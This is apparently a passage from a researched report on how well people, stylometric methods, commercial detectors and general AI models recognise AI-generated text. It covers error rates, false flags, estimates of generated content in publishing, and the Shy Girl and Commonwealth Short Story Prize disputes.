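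The evidence on video is older and more mixed. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) summarises tests in which people did only slightly better than chance on videos of someone talking, and another test in which they recognised fabricated political speeches at least 80% of the time. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, combinations of video, sound and text appear easier to recognise than text or sound alone. This makes sense, since people need both picture and sound to notice a mismatch between lips and voice. But these results can't show how convincing the video generators of 2026 are.

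The table brings together the main results. Guessing would give 50% in every row.

| Material | Judges | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles under 1,000 words | 4 people with little practice | 52% correct | Russell and colleagues |
| Articles under 1,000 words | 5 practised users of chatbots | 91% correct on average; majority right on 299 of 300 | Russell and colleagues |
| Texts in nine languages, mostly in pairs | 19 specialists | 87.6% correct | Wang and colleagues |
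| Pairs of short stories | 905 adults | about 40% and 52% correct | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |
| Hotel reviews | 7,066 completed public quizzes | 64.8% correct | Lancaster University |
| Photographs of people | 165 adults online | 54% correct | Pavão |
| Landscapes, buildings and interiors | 104 adults | 63.7% of generated pictures recognised | Högemann and colleagues, in Ramos |
| Faces | 250 adults | 61% correct | Chow and colleagues, in Ramos |
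| Korean speech | 36 native speakers | 75.4% correct | Yoon and colleagues, in Ramos |
| Singing | 883 completed public quizzes | 54.6% correct | Lancaster University |
| Video of political speeches | Participants in a large study before 2025 | 80% or more correct | *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* |

### Liking generated work and failing to recognise it

Reports on *Bot or not* combined the finding that people couldn't pick out ChatGPT's stories with another experiment, in which 1,682 participants rated its stories more highly than human ones. The second finding is closer to evidence against the first than for it. If people perceived no difference between the two kinds of story, they would rate them equally on average. A consistent preference means that readers perceive a difference, even if they don't know where it comes from.

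A preference can even cause wrong guesses. If 60% of readers prefer the generated story in a pair, and every reader assumes the one they prefer is human, 40% will guess correctly, as in the first of the two guessing experiments. Nobody has shown that those readers reasoned this way, but if they did, telling them that chatbots can write the better story might improve their accuracy.

People can also recognise generated text and still like it. The specialists in Wang and colleagues' study recognised most of the generated texts, yet their preferences were evenly split between human and generated texts. When they could not clearly identify the source, they leaned strongly towards the generated text.

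People's beliefs about who made a work affect how they judge it. Participants in *Bot or not* rated a story higher when told that a person had written it, whether or not this was true. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes experiments in which people enjoyed the same text less if they believed that AI was involved. Presenting the AI as more human, or the work as a collaboration, did not reliably remove the effect. Garcia and colleagues found that people were less likely to agree with a justification for a moral judgement if they believed AI had generated it, whatever its real source. A preference for generated work in a blind test might therefore shrink or disappear once readers learned to recognise such work.

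Readers' preferences vary from study to study, even when they aren't told who or what wrote each text. *Bot or not* used three stories from each source, so one unusually good or dull story could have strongly affected the ratings. Appel, Malecki and colleagues used 100 stories by students and 100 that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions, and their readers found ChatGPT's less absorbing. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, trained writers preferred human passages to a model's until the researchers fine-tuned the model on an author's books.

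### How quickly these tests go out of date

A recent paper may describe fairly old models. *Interrupting the Chain* appeared in August 2026, but the commercial models it tested were GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. Participants recognised 44.6% of the generated news items with true content and 58.6% of those with fabricated content. A study that Wang and colleagues presented at a conference in July 2026 also concerns models of GPT-4o's generation.

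Newer models may not change the results much for people without practice, whose accuracy on online profiles was already close to 50% in 2023. Better imitations would lower it further only if they led people to favour the wrong answer. People with practice are much more accurate, so their accuracy could fall further. The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary more than any other clue, and GPT-6 Astra already uses the well-known marks of AI writing less often than people do.

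But regular users of newer models can learn to spot new signs of generated text, such as Astra's habit of adding unsupported qualifications. Old results could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well today's readers do. Comparing accuracy across years can't show which, because the readers, texts and models all changed at once. The same readers would need to judge articles by older and newer models on the same topics. Russell and colleagues came close when they moved from GPT-4o to o1-pro, but they also changed the topics. Four of their five readers recognised the new model's articles about as well as before, and the fifth missed 25 out of 30.

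## What can machine tests of style establish?

People may use programs that measure style to answer different questions about authorship, and a test that answers one can be useless for another. A teacher may want to know whether a chatbot wrote an essay, and a scholar may want to know which of several novelists wrote an anonymous book. A court may have to decide whether a disputed letter is by the person whose name is on it. Even a perfect AI detector can't show that a student wrote an essay, because it would also label the essay human if the student had paid a friend to write it.

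### Counting common words

Scholars used statistics in disputes over authorship long before chatbots existed. Their best-known method is Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002. It compares how often the most common words appear in each text, mainly function words such as "the", "and" and "but". Writers use these words whatever the subject and rarely think about them, so how often they appear reflects habit more than topic.

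The program standardises the rates first, because "the" is so common that it would otherwise swamp every other word. It takes a word's rate in the text, subtracts the average rate in a comparison collection and divides by the standard deviation. The result, *z*, is how many standard deviations the text lies above or below the average. Delta is the mean absolute difference between the *z*-scores of the disputed text, T, and those of a candidate author, A, over *n* words:

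Δ(T, A) = (1/*n*) × Σ |*z*ᵢ(T) − *z*ᵢ(A)|

The table gives invented rates per 1,000 words, with the *z*-scores in brackets.

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 65 (0.5) | 70 (1.0) | 60 (0.0) |
| and | 30 | 5 | 25 (−1.0) | 25 (−1.0) | 35 (1.0) |
| but | 5 | 2 | 6 (0.5) | 7 (1.0) | 4 (−0.5) |

For author A the differences are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so Delta is 0.33. For author B they are 0.5, 2 and 1, so Delta is 1.17. The disputed text is much closer to A. Real studies usually compare the frequencies of a hundred or more words.

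Delta always produces a nearest candidate, even if somebody else wrote the text. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) uses it to find the most likely author among the writers in its collection, so it can't identify anyone outside that collection. *Does Burrows' Delta really confirm that Rowling and Galbraith are the same author?* (2024) retested the crime novels that J. K. Rowling published as Robert Galbraith. Some forms of Delta worked, but others gave uncertain results even though the author is known. A method that adds unrelated "impostor" authors and checks whether the candidate is still the closest match did better.

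O'Sullivan (2025), in *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*, used Delta to compare short stories by people and models. Crowd workers had written 250 stories about someone who falls in love with an artificial human. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written 80 from the same prompts, and Llama 3 70B had written 50. O'Sullivan calculated the distance between every pair of stories using the 100 most common words, then grouped the closest ones. Each model's stories formed a tight cluster, with GPT-4's tighter than GPT-3.5's, while the human stories were widely spread. A few GPT-3.5 stories landed in or near the human clusters.

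This is good evidence that those models had a collective style, but it doesn't provide an error rate for a single story. The human stories had to be 150 to 500 words long. A word that averages 10 uses per 1,000 words will appear about three times in a 300-word story, give or take 1.7 by chance, an error of nearly 60%. In 5,000 words the error falls to about 14%. O'Sullivan therefore warns against using stylometry to accuse students, whose writing also changes with the task, their progress and the help they get.

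The models in that study are now old, and the distance may have shrunk. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) reviews a study of Japanese texts in which OpenAI's o1 wrote more like people than GPT-4o did. In Mikros's own work, GPT-4o's imitations of an author resembled one another but could still be told apart from the author's real texts.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

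Another kind of test uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. The program runs the text through the model and records the probability of each token, given the tokens before it. The usual summary is perplexity, which *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) defines as

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *P*(token *t* | earlier tokens))

for a text of *N* tokens. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8. If the last probability is 0.001 instead, it rises to about 11, so a single surprising word can have a large effect. A related measure, burstiness, is how much perplexity varies from sentence to sentence. Early detectors treated low perplexity and low burstiness as signs of a machine, because models tend to choose likely words while people are more uneven.

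Predictability can also identify human authors. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small model on the books of each of eight authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. They measured how well every model predicted a book it had not seen. The model trained on the book's author always predicted it best. The method also attributed the disputed fifteenth *Oz* book to Ruth Plumly Thompson, now its accepted author, instead of L. Frank Baum. But each model needed about 643,000 tokens of its author's work, far more than most people have published.

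Low perplexity has a basic weakness as a test for AI because some human writing is predictable too. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers of English wrote before ChatGPT. The four simplest predictability tests, run at their default settings, flagged between 99.8% and 100% of the manuscripts as AI-written. A stricter threshold would have flagged fewer of them but also caught less AI text.

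More refined tests compare a text's predictability with an expected level. Binoculars, which uses two language models to do this, flagged almost none of Park and colleagues' manuscripts. That low rate of false positives doesn't show that it can detect machine text, since a detector that never flagged anything would have none. The benchmark site Wizwand's *AI Text Detection on Vanilla Generations 1.0 (test)* lists Binoculars as catching 52% of undisguised texts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9% of DeepSeek-R1's and none of GPT-5's. The list is second-hand, but it is consistent with *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, in which Tufts, Zhao and Li found that Binoculars and six other detectors did poorly on unfamiliar models and subjects.

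Changes in the models probably explain part of this decline. These tests don't have access to the probabilities a commercial chatbot assigns to words, so they use a smaller open model as a stand-in. The stand-in becomes less useful as training moves the chatbot's prose further from ordinary text. Clark and colleagues found that recent leading models use rare word combinations more often than people do, which should make the models' writing score as less predictable, and therefore more human, on such a test.

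### Trained detectors

A trained detector learns from labelled examples, so it can use any feature that separates human from generated text. But it may do badly on text unlike its examples. In Park and colleagues' test, an old detector based on the RoBERTa model flagged 93% of the human manuscripts as generated. The company Pangram Labs tries to prevent such errors by "hard-negative mining", in which developers look for human texts that the detector wrongly flags and add them to its training data.

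Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared RoBERTa with three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. They used 1,992 human passages from news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of reviews, and passages generated by four 2025 models. On medium and long passages, Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives. It was also the only detector that could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without missing much more generated text. GPTZero and Originality.ai did less well, and Jabarian and Imas judged RoBERTa unsuitable for important decisions. In part of the analysis they chose each detector's threshold using the same passages they tested it on, which inflates all four detectors' results, but Pangram did about as well with thresholds set in advance. They declared no conflicts of interest.

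In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested the three commercial detectors on newer models. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022, by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote two sets of passages. For the first set, the prompt only named a subject, as in "Write a short story about a lost dog". For the second, the prompt included five passages by one of the 99 writers and asked the model to imitate that writer's style.

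| Detector | Human passages flagged | Missed with a basic prompt | Missed when imitating an author | Missed when imitating a scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | under 1% | 18% | 29% |

The detectors caught nearly everything that the models wrote in their default style. When the prompts included a few examples of another style, the detectors missed a tenth or more of the passages, even though the prompts did not mention detectors. They missed imitations of scientists most often, perhaps because scientific prose is already uniform and gives a detector less evidence. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's imitations of scientists. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. If "mixed" counts as a catch, Pangram's overall miss rate for imitations falls from 10% to 6%.

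GPTZero's results complicate the case against predictability. Epoch AI describes GPTZero, which did about as well as Pangram, as relying on perplexity and burstiness, but Desai and colleagues list it among the trained classifiers. If it combines the two approaches, predictability may still be useful alongside other signals, even though it fails on its own.

A detector with no false positives in 495 passages could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%, so larger samples are more informative. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran a newer version of Pangram on 20,100 web pages from a control period chosen to exclude machine text. Pangram flagged two pages, or 0.01%, while an open detector flagged 1,593, or about 8%.

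FICS Research's *Commercial AI text detectors lack robustness for high stakes environments* (2026) describes a University of Florida study with much harsher findings. A simple change to the model left commercial detectors unable to tell its text from human writing, so the study concluded that they are unreliable and unfit for judging academic cases. The two sets of results are compatible, since a detector can be very accurate on text nobody has tried to disguise and still fail on disguised text. A low false positive rate is a reason to trust a flag, but it doesn't make the absence of a flag good evidence of a human author.

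### Asking a general model

In May 2026 critics accused the author of a story in the running for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Many people mocked *Granta*, which had published the story, for asking Claude whether AI had written it. An inquiry cleared the author, and the story won the prize. Asking a chatbot had been a poor method for years. Desai and colleagues tested models on prose from four kinds of human and AI authorship, weighted equally. GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly judged who had written the prose only 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, was right 94% of the time.

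The largest of these tests covered 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. The models classified each document separately, without web access or examples, by who wrote the prose and who supplied the ideas. The table shows the results for prose. The human texts are 9,687 English documents of trusted authorship. The last column covers texts in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote, rewrote or polished the words.

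| System | Human texts flagged | Fully generated texts caught | AI prose with human ideas caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 0% | 96.7% | not scored |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 97.3% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.10% | 98.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.10% | 98.9% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.15% | 93.4% | 62.5% |

The strongest general models match a specialised detector on fully generated text. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one human document and Pangram none, a difference too small to rank them. The open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, wrongly flagged about twenty times as many human documents as Opus 5.5 or Sol.

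Many of the documents were public before the newest models finished training, so the models might have recognised them. Desai and colleagues checked this with 200 stories from after the training cutoffs, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4 percentage points. Opus 5.5 also sometimes cited a year before chatbots existed as proof that a text was human, which misled it badly when a model had rewritten an old human text. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026 to test whether the models were simply relying on dates, the three strongest models changed at most four verdicts each.

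Bradley Emi, a co-author of the paper, works for Pangram Labs, which gave the team free credits. Another co-author works for Google DeepMind, and Google funded part of the research. Some of the checks on new articles used Pangram's verdicts as the standard, so they can't reveal errors that Pangram shares with the models. But the main finding hardly favours Pangram, since it suggests that customers could get similar accuracy from GPT-6.1 Sol for $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 from Pangram at list prices. Jabarian and Imas also found very low false positive rates for Pangram, as did Epoch AI.

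### From an error rate to an accusation

A teacher who sees an essay flagged as generated needs to know how likely the flag is to be wrong, and can't work that out from the false positive rate alone. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which 5% are generated, using a detector with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. On average, the detector flags 47.5 of the 50 generated essays and 9.5 of the 950 human ones, so one in six of its 57 flags is wrong.

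A lower false positive rate helps a great deal. The table keeps the other figures the same.

| False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.5 | 9.5 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 47.5 | 4.75 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 47.5 | 0.95 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 47.5 | 0.1 | 0.2% |

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many of the essays are generated. With a false positive rate of 1%, slightly more than half of the flags are wrong if one essay in a hundred is generated, but only about 1% are wrong if half the essays are generated. A university can't look up what proportion of its essays are generated, and that proportion probably varies between courses.

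Repeated checks increase a student's risk of a false flag. If a student writes 40 essays without AI and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is about 33%. The errors are probably not independent, though, because a writing style that triggers one false flag is likely to trigger another. Most students would then never get a false flag and a few would get several, and a disciplinary panel might mistake those repeated flags for strong evidence of guilt.

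### Short and mixed texts

The best detection results come from texts of several hundred words. Desai and colleagues' documents averaged 751 words. Jabarian and Imas also tested passages of under 50 words and found that Pangram's accuracy largely held up, but they judged GPTZero and Originality.ai unsuitable for texts that short. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that most detectors have a recommended minimum length, which is 300 words for Turnitin, a checker many universities use. A verdict on a tweet or a short exam answer therefore deserves much less trust than one on an essay.

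Many real texts are also partly human and partly generated, and detectors handle these less well. *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports on a test in which the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays through Turnitin. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays but struggled with the partly generated ones. Desai and colleagues found a similar gap. The three strongest general models in their study caught at least 97% of fully generated texts, but only 81% to 83% of those in which a model had worked from a person's ideas.

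Some of these misses depend on what counts as AI prose. One of the collections includes texts in which a model changed a median of only 2% of the words. Desai and colleagues counted all of them as AI prose, but did not score Pangram on this group because it labels a text as AI-assisted only when the changes pass a certain threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix commas could be an honest author or a cheat depending on the rule, and a more accurate detector would not settle which rule is right. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) also suggests a practical difficulty, since a detector has no single pattern to learn if editing leaves no consistent mark.

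People can also put a model's ideas into their own words. Ideally, every system in Desai and colleagues' table would label such prose as human, since a person wrote it, but a teacher might still object. The collection had only 50 examples, all short stories, and the three strongest models in the table correctly identified the ideas as machine-generated 62% to 72% of the time.

### Second-language writers

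In 2023 Liang and colleagues found that several popular detectors were more likely to flag writing by non-native English speakers, including essays for the TOEFL, an English examination, than writing by native speakers. They pointed to low perplexity and burstiness as a likely cause. Someone with a smaller vocabulary tends to choose common words and simple sentences, which are easier for a language model to predict. Turnitin replied that its detector showed a significant difference between the two groups only for texts under its 300-word minimum.

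Comparisons between groups of writers can't fully isolate the effect of language, because the groups may also write about different things. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by using 135,389 manuscripts from an editing company that employs one of the researchers. Each manuscript had two versions, the non-native author's original and a native speaker's edit, so the subject and author were the same in both. The table shows false positive rates for some of the detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022.

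| Detector | Original | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood (simple predictability) | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (refined predictability) | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars (refined predictability) | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RADAR (trained) | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE (trained) | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Editing more than halved MAGE's rate but raised Fast-DetectGPT's, whereas it should have lowered all the rates if detectors simply penalised non-native English. Detectors therefore respond to different features of style, and a writer whose work passes one may be flagged by another. The test did not include commercial detectors, so it can't show whether they have the same problem.

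The evidence on current commercial detectors is more reassuring, though less direct. Desai and colleagues' collection includes 657 essays by learners of English, and Pangram flagged none of the English human texts. A better test of fairness would compare the same detector's results on native and non-native writers doing the same task. Other groups have been studied less. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI, but calls the evidence so far anecdotal. In languages other than English, missed texts are a bigger problem. Pangram 4 caught 71% of the generated non-English texts in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, and an open detector caught 36%.

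### Naming the author

Leading models can identify many authors from one text, without a list of candidates. Desai and colleagues' most striking evidence comes from 15,136 anonymous peer reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. One of the researchers, who had been a chair of the conference, ran this test alone. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Opus 5.5 for 49%, Gemini 4 Argon for 38% and GPT-6.1 Sol for 22%.

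Fable 5.2 identified writers more often when it had probably seen more of their work. The researchers asked it to rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It named the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and for none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it named the account behind 69% of comments by users with more than 500 recent posts in the same forum, and 2% of those by users with none. It named the writer of every new story by someone with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but of only 4% of those by people without a profile there. It also did better on longer stories, naming the writer of 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

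A model can identify an author from citations and subject matter as well as style. Reviewers cite their own work and return to their favourite subjects. In a set of published reviews, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of those that cited the reviewer's own papers and 17% of the rest. In another test, Opus 5.5 was given the full text of 34 recent papers and named at least one author for 76% of them. When it was given only the title and abstract and asked to name researchers who work on the problem, it named one of the authors 53% of the time. Much of its success may therefore come from associating researchers with topics, although the full text clearly helped.

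On the public texts, when Fable 5.2 gave its answer a confidence of at least 25%, the answer was correct 87% of the time. This makes the method useful for finding leads and a threat to anyone who relies on anonymity, but about one in eight of these answers was wrong, which is far too many to support an accusation.

### What a match proves

A style match is evidence that a text resembles one person's writing more than the other writing in the comparison. That evidence is weaker if many other people would also match. Mikros describes how twelve expressions, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", linked the manifesto of the Unabomber, an American terrorist, to earlier writings by Ted Kaczynski. Many people use each of these expressions, but very few use all twelve.

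The possibility of imitation can weaken even a close stylistic match as evidence of authorship. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum, had it write comments in that Reddit user's style, and then asked it who had written them. For 45% of the 166 accounts that it knew well and had recognised from real comments, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the person imitated. The same test might therefore attribute a forged text to an innocent person.

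A detector's verdict is also hard to check. A plagiarism checker can show the source that a student copied, and anyone can compare the two texts. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points out that a detector has no such source, and that its percentage score isn't necessarily the probability that its verdict is right. General-purpose models do give reasons and quote passages, which a teacher can check against the essay, but those reasons may not be what produced the verdict.

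A US federal judge deciding whether to admit expert evidence considers whether experts have tested the method, its error rate and how widely specialists accept it. Even an accurate commercial detector may have difficulty meeting this standard, because its maker can update it without notice, and a published error rate may then apply to a version that no longer exists.

To check a claim of authorship, an examiner also needs undisputed writing by the same person, preferably of the same kind and from the same period, and comparable writing by others. A few short essays by a student aren't enough for a reliable comparison, and even a famous novelist may have had help from an editor or a chatbot. Drafts, notes and a document's editing history are better evidence of how someone produced a text, because a text can match a person's style even if that person didn't write it.

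## How recognisable is generated text when nobody hides it?

Detectors catch nearly all text that models write in their default style, and everyday use produces mostly text of this kind. Someone who wants a weather report or a chapter of a romance can type a short request and keep the result. A short request leaves most of the wording to the model's defaults, and rewriting the result would take up the time the person hoped to save. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, mention an author identified as "Coral Hart", who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year. That is more than one every two days, which leaves little time for editing.

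Most people who publish generated text don't mention AI, even if they do nothing to disguise the text, so researchers have to use the writing itself to estimate how much is generated.

### Measuring a whole collection

A sign that is too weak to identify one text can still show how much of a large collection is generated. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human articles and 5% of generated ones. If it appears in 2% of 100,000 new articles, about a quarter of them are generated:

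share generated = (observed rate − human rate) / (machine rate − human rate) = (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 25%

But humans would have written three in eight of the articles that contain the word, so it would be reckless to accuse anyone based on it.

The same formula works for a detector, with its false positive rate as the human rate and its recall as the machine rate. The false positive rate can be measured on articles from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because hardly anyone was publishing generated articles then and nearly every flag must be an error. If a detector flags 0.1% of the old articles and 9.1% of the new ones, false positives explain very little of the rise. Missed texts affect the estimate more. The true share would be about 9.5% with a recall of 95%, and about 13% with a recall of 70%.

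The check assumes that people still write as they did before 2022. If human use of the word in the example had risen from 1% to 1.5%, the estimate should have been 14% instead of 25%. A good detector is less sensitive to such changes, since doubling its false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would lower the estimate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. But some of the old articles may have been in the detector's training data, which would make the check look better than it should.

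### Newspapers, economics papers and novels

Researchers have used Pangram to measure how much text is generated in several kinds of publication. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran it on articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Goldsmith-Pinkham ran it on economics papers from the preprint server arXiv and on working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Chakrabarty and colleagues ran it on the full text of novels self-published on Amazon.

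| Material | What counts | Share | Check on older text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186,507 newspaper articles | All or part of the article flagged | 9.1% | 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces flagged (0.1%) |
| arXiv economics papers | At least one flagged passage of 300 words | almost 50% | almost none flagged in 2022 |
| NBER working papers | At least one flagged passage of 300 words | about 25% | almost none flagged in 2022 |
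| 14,419 self-published novels, 2023–2026 | More than 25% of the text flagged | 20% | no books from before 2023 |

The newspaper figure counts both articles that Pangram labelled fully generated (5.2%) and those it labelled mixed (3.9%). The rate was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. For articles in languages other than English, it was 31%. The check on older text used opinion pieces from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, which are unlike much of what small-town papers publish, such as weather reports. The false positive rate for local news could therefore differ, though it would have to be dozens of times higher to explain the result.

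Several of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, so a comparison with a competitor's detector is useful. On a test set of 1,000 articles, GPTZero gave the same label to 98.4% of the articles Pangram labelled human and 78.4% of those it labelled AI. If those rates held for the whole collection, GPTZero would have flagged about 8.6% of it as AI. The two detectors would give similar totals but label many individual articles differently, so the comparison supports the overall estimate but not accusations against individual reporters.

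Goldsmith-Pinkham's figures could include some false flags, because a long paper has many passages that a detector could misjudge, but the check on papers from 2022 suggests that this happens rarely. A single flagged passage could still be an introduction that an economist asked a chatbot to polish, so the figures don't mean that models wrote half of the economics on arXiv. Goldsmith-Pinkham discloses in the post that Pangram provided $5,000 in credits for the work.

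For the novels, Chakrabarty and colleagues drew a random sample of books, excluding those with almost no sales. They divided each book into chapters and calculated the share of passages that Pangram did not label as human. In 20% of the books, more than 25% of the passages were flagged, and another 17.1% of the books had some flagged text. This second group is more vulnerable to error. Pangram 3.3 has a reported false positive rate of 0.04% for whole texts. If the same rate applied to each of 250 passages in a novel, nearly one human novel in ten would have at least one false flag, and such novels would make up about 7 of the 17.1 percentage points. But books with no flagged text accounted for nearly all sales in early 2023, which suggests that false flags are rarer than that. Chance errors are very unlikely to put a human novel in the first group, since Pangram would have to mislabel more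 than 60 of its 250 passages.

Estimates for the web are higher. Goldsmith-Pinkham cites Dolezal and colleagues, who found that up to 35% of the websites uploaded in a month in the first half of 2025 were generated or AI-assisted. Druck's figure, half of all new articles, covers a different kind of page. Because the material and thresholds vary so much, the percentages can't be averaged into one share for all writing.

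### Easy to detect, but seldom noticed

None of the novels in the sample disclosed whether they contained generated text. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged newspaper articles by hand and found that 193 of the authors had not disclosed any use of AI. Many buyers of the novels either didn't notice or didn't mind. Books above the 25% line sold less well than average, but their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The highest-earning one sold 80,431 copies in its first year.

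An experiment can distinguish readers who don't notice generated text from readers who don't mind it, which sales figures can't do. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email, such as an apology, and to give their impression of the sender. They told one group that the sender had written the message, another that AI had generated it, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about its origin. A second experiment brought the total to more than 1,300 people, and a journal published the research in 2026.

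In *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, Molnar reports that people who knew AI had generated a message called the sender "lazy" and "insincere", while those who believed the sender had written the same words called the sender "genuine" and "thoughtful". People told nothing about the message's origin were just as positive as those who believed a person had written it. Even those who knew AI might have written it judged the sender more favourably than Zhu and Molnar thought was warranted.

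Zhu and Molnar inferred how much people suspected AI from their impressions of the sender. They assumed that an uncertain reader's impression is a weighted average:

impression = P(human) × impression if human + P(AI) × impression if AI

If a reader would give the sender 6 points for writing the message and 3 for generating it, a reader who thought the two equally likely would give 4.5. A reader who gives 6 either thinks AI very unlikely or hasn't considered it. The uninformed group's impressions were virtually the same as those of the group told that a person had written the message, so the average suspicion must have been close to zero. Yet 46% of the participants in the first experiment had used AI to write messages themselves in the previous two weeks.

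People who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious than the other participants. Experienced chatbot users are very good at picking out generated articles when researchers ask them to, but nobody asked these participants to look for generated text. A short email also has fewer clues than an article, and readers have little reason to be on guard when the sender is imaginary. Molnar expects people to be more suspicious in some real settings, such as universities.

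The results give senders a reason not to disclose AI use, because recipients think less of someone who admits it and treat someone who says nothing as the author. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found an "AI penalty" for messages written with AI assistance as well as for fully generated ones.

### *Shy Girl*

Readers became suspicious of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that Mia Ballard self-published in February 2025. It had good early reviews and thousands of ratings on Goodreads, according to The Washington Times (2026). Hachette released it in Britain that autumn and planned an American edition for spring 2026. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) reports that readers had complained for months about the prose and a lack of depth.

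Hachette cancelled the American edition of the horror novel *Shy Girl* and stopped selling the British one in March 2026, a day after the New York Times presented it with evidence that much of the book was generated. The company had done its own investigation and concluded that large portions were generated, according to The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*. In *StoryScope*, Russell and colleagues report that about 78% of the novel was flagged as generated, and call it the first commercially published novel to be cancelled over AI allegations.

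Ballard denies having used AI and says that an acquaintance she hired to edit the original version did, according to For Reading Addicts' *Publisher pulls horror novel amid AI claims* (2026). Hachette's decision to pull the book doesn't establish who was responsible for the generated text. A detector can't establish that either, because chatbot text has the same features whether the author or an editor generated it.

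### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The dispute over the Commonwealth Short Story Prize began when a reader recognised a style. In May 2026 the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean regional prize for "The Serpent in the Grove", which the judges had praised for its "voice of restraint and quiet authority". Two days after the announcement, the writer Nabeel Qureshi posted that ChatGPT had generated the story, citing its "Not X, not Y, but Z" sentences and its use of "hums". Another user ran it through Pangram, which labelled it 100% AI-generated.

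Pangram's *AI is writing prize-winning fiction* describes how the company then scanned every regional winner since 2012. According to Scroll, Pangram flagged three of the five winners from 2026 and one from 2025, but none from earlier years. Claude gave *Granta* a more guarded answer. Rausing (2026), the magazine's publisher, quoted Claude as concluding that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but that a few oddly specific passages counted against pure AI authorship. Rausing added that the truth might never be known.

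The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, refused to use AI checkers. Its director-general, Farook (2026), argued in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that the checkers were fallible and that giving them unpublished fiction raised problems of consent and ownership. The second objection was weak for the winning stories, which *Granta* had already published. The Foundation instead interviewed all five regional winners and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. On 22 June, in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, Farook announced that the Foundation was satisfied that none of the winners had used AI to write their stories. Nazir then won the overall prize. Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* reports that he said he had written six or seven drafts, often by dictating to his phone. *Granta* ended its partnership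 with the prize.

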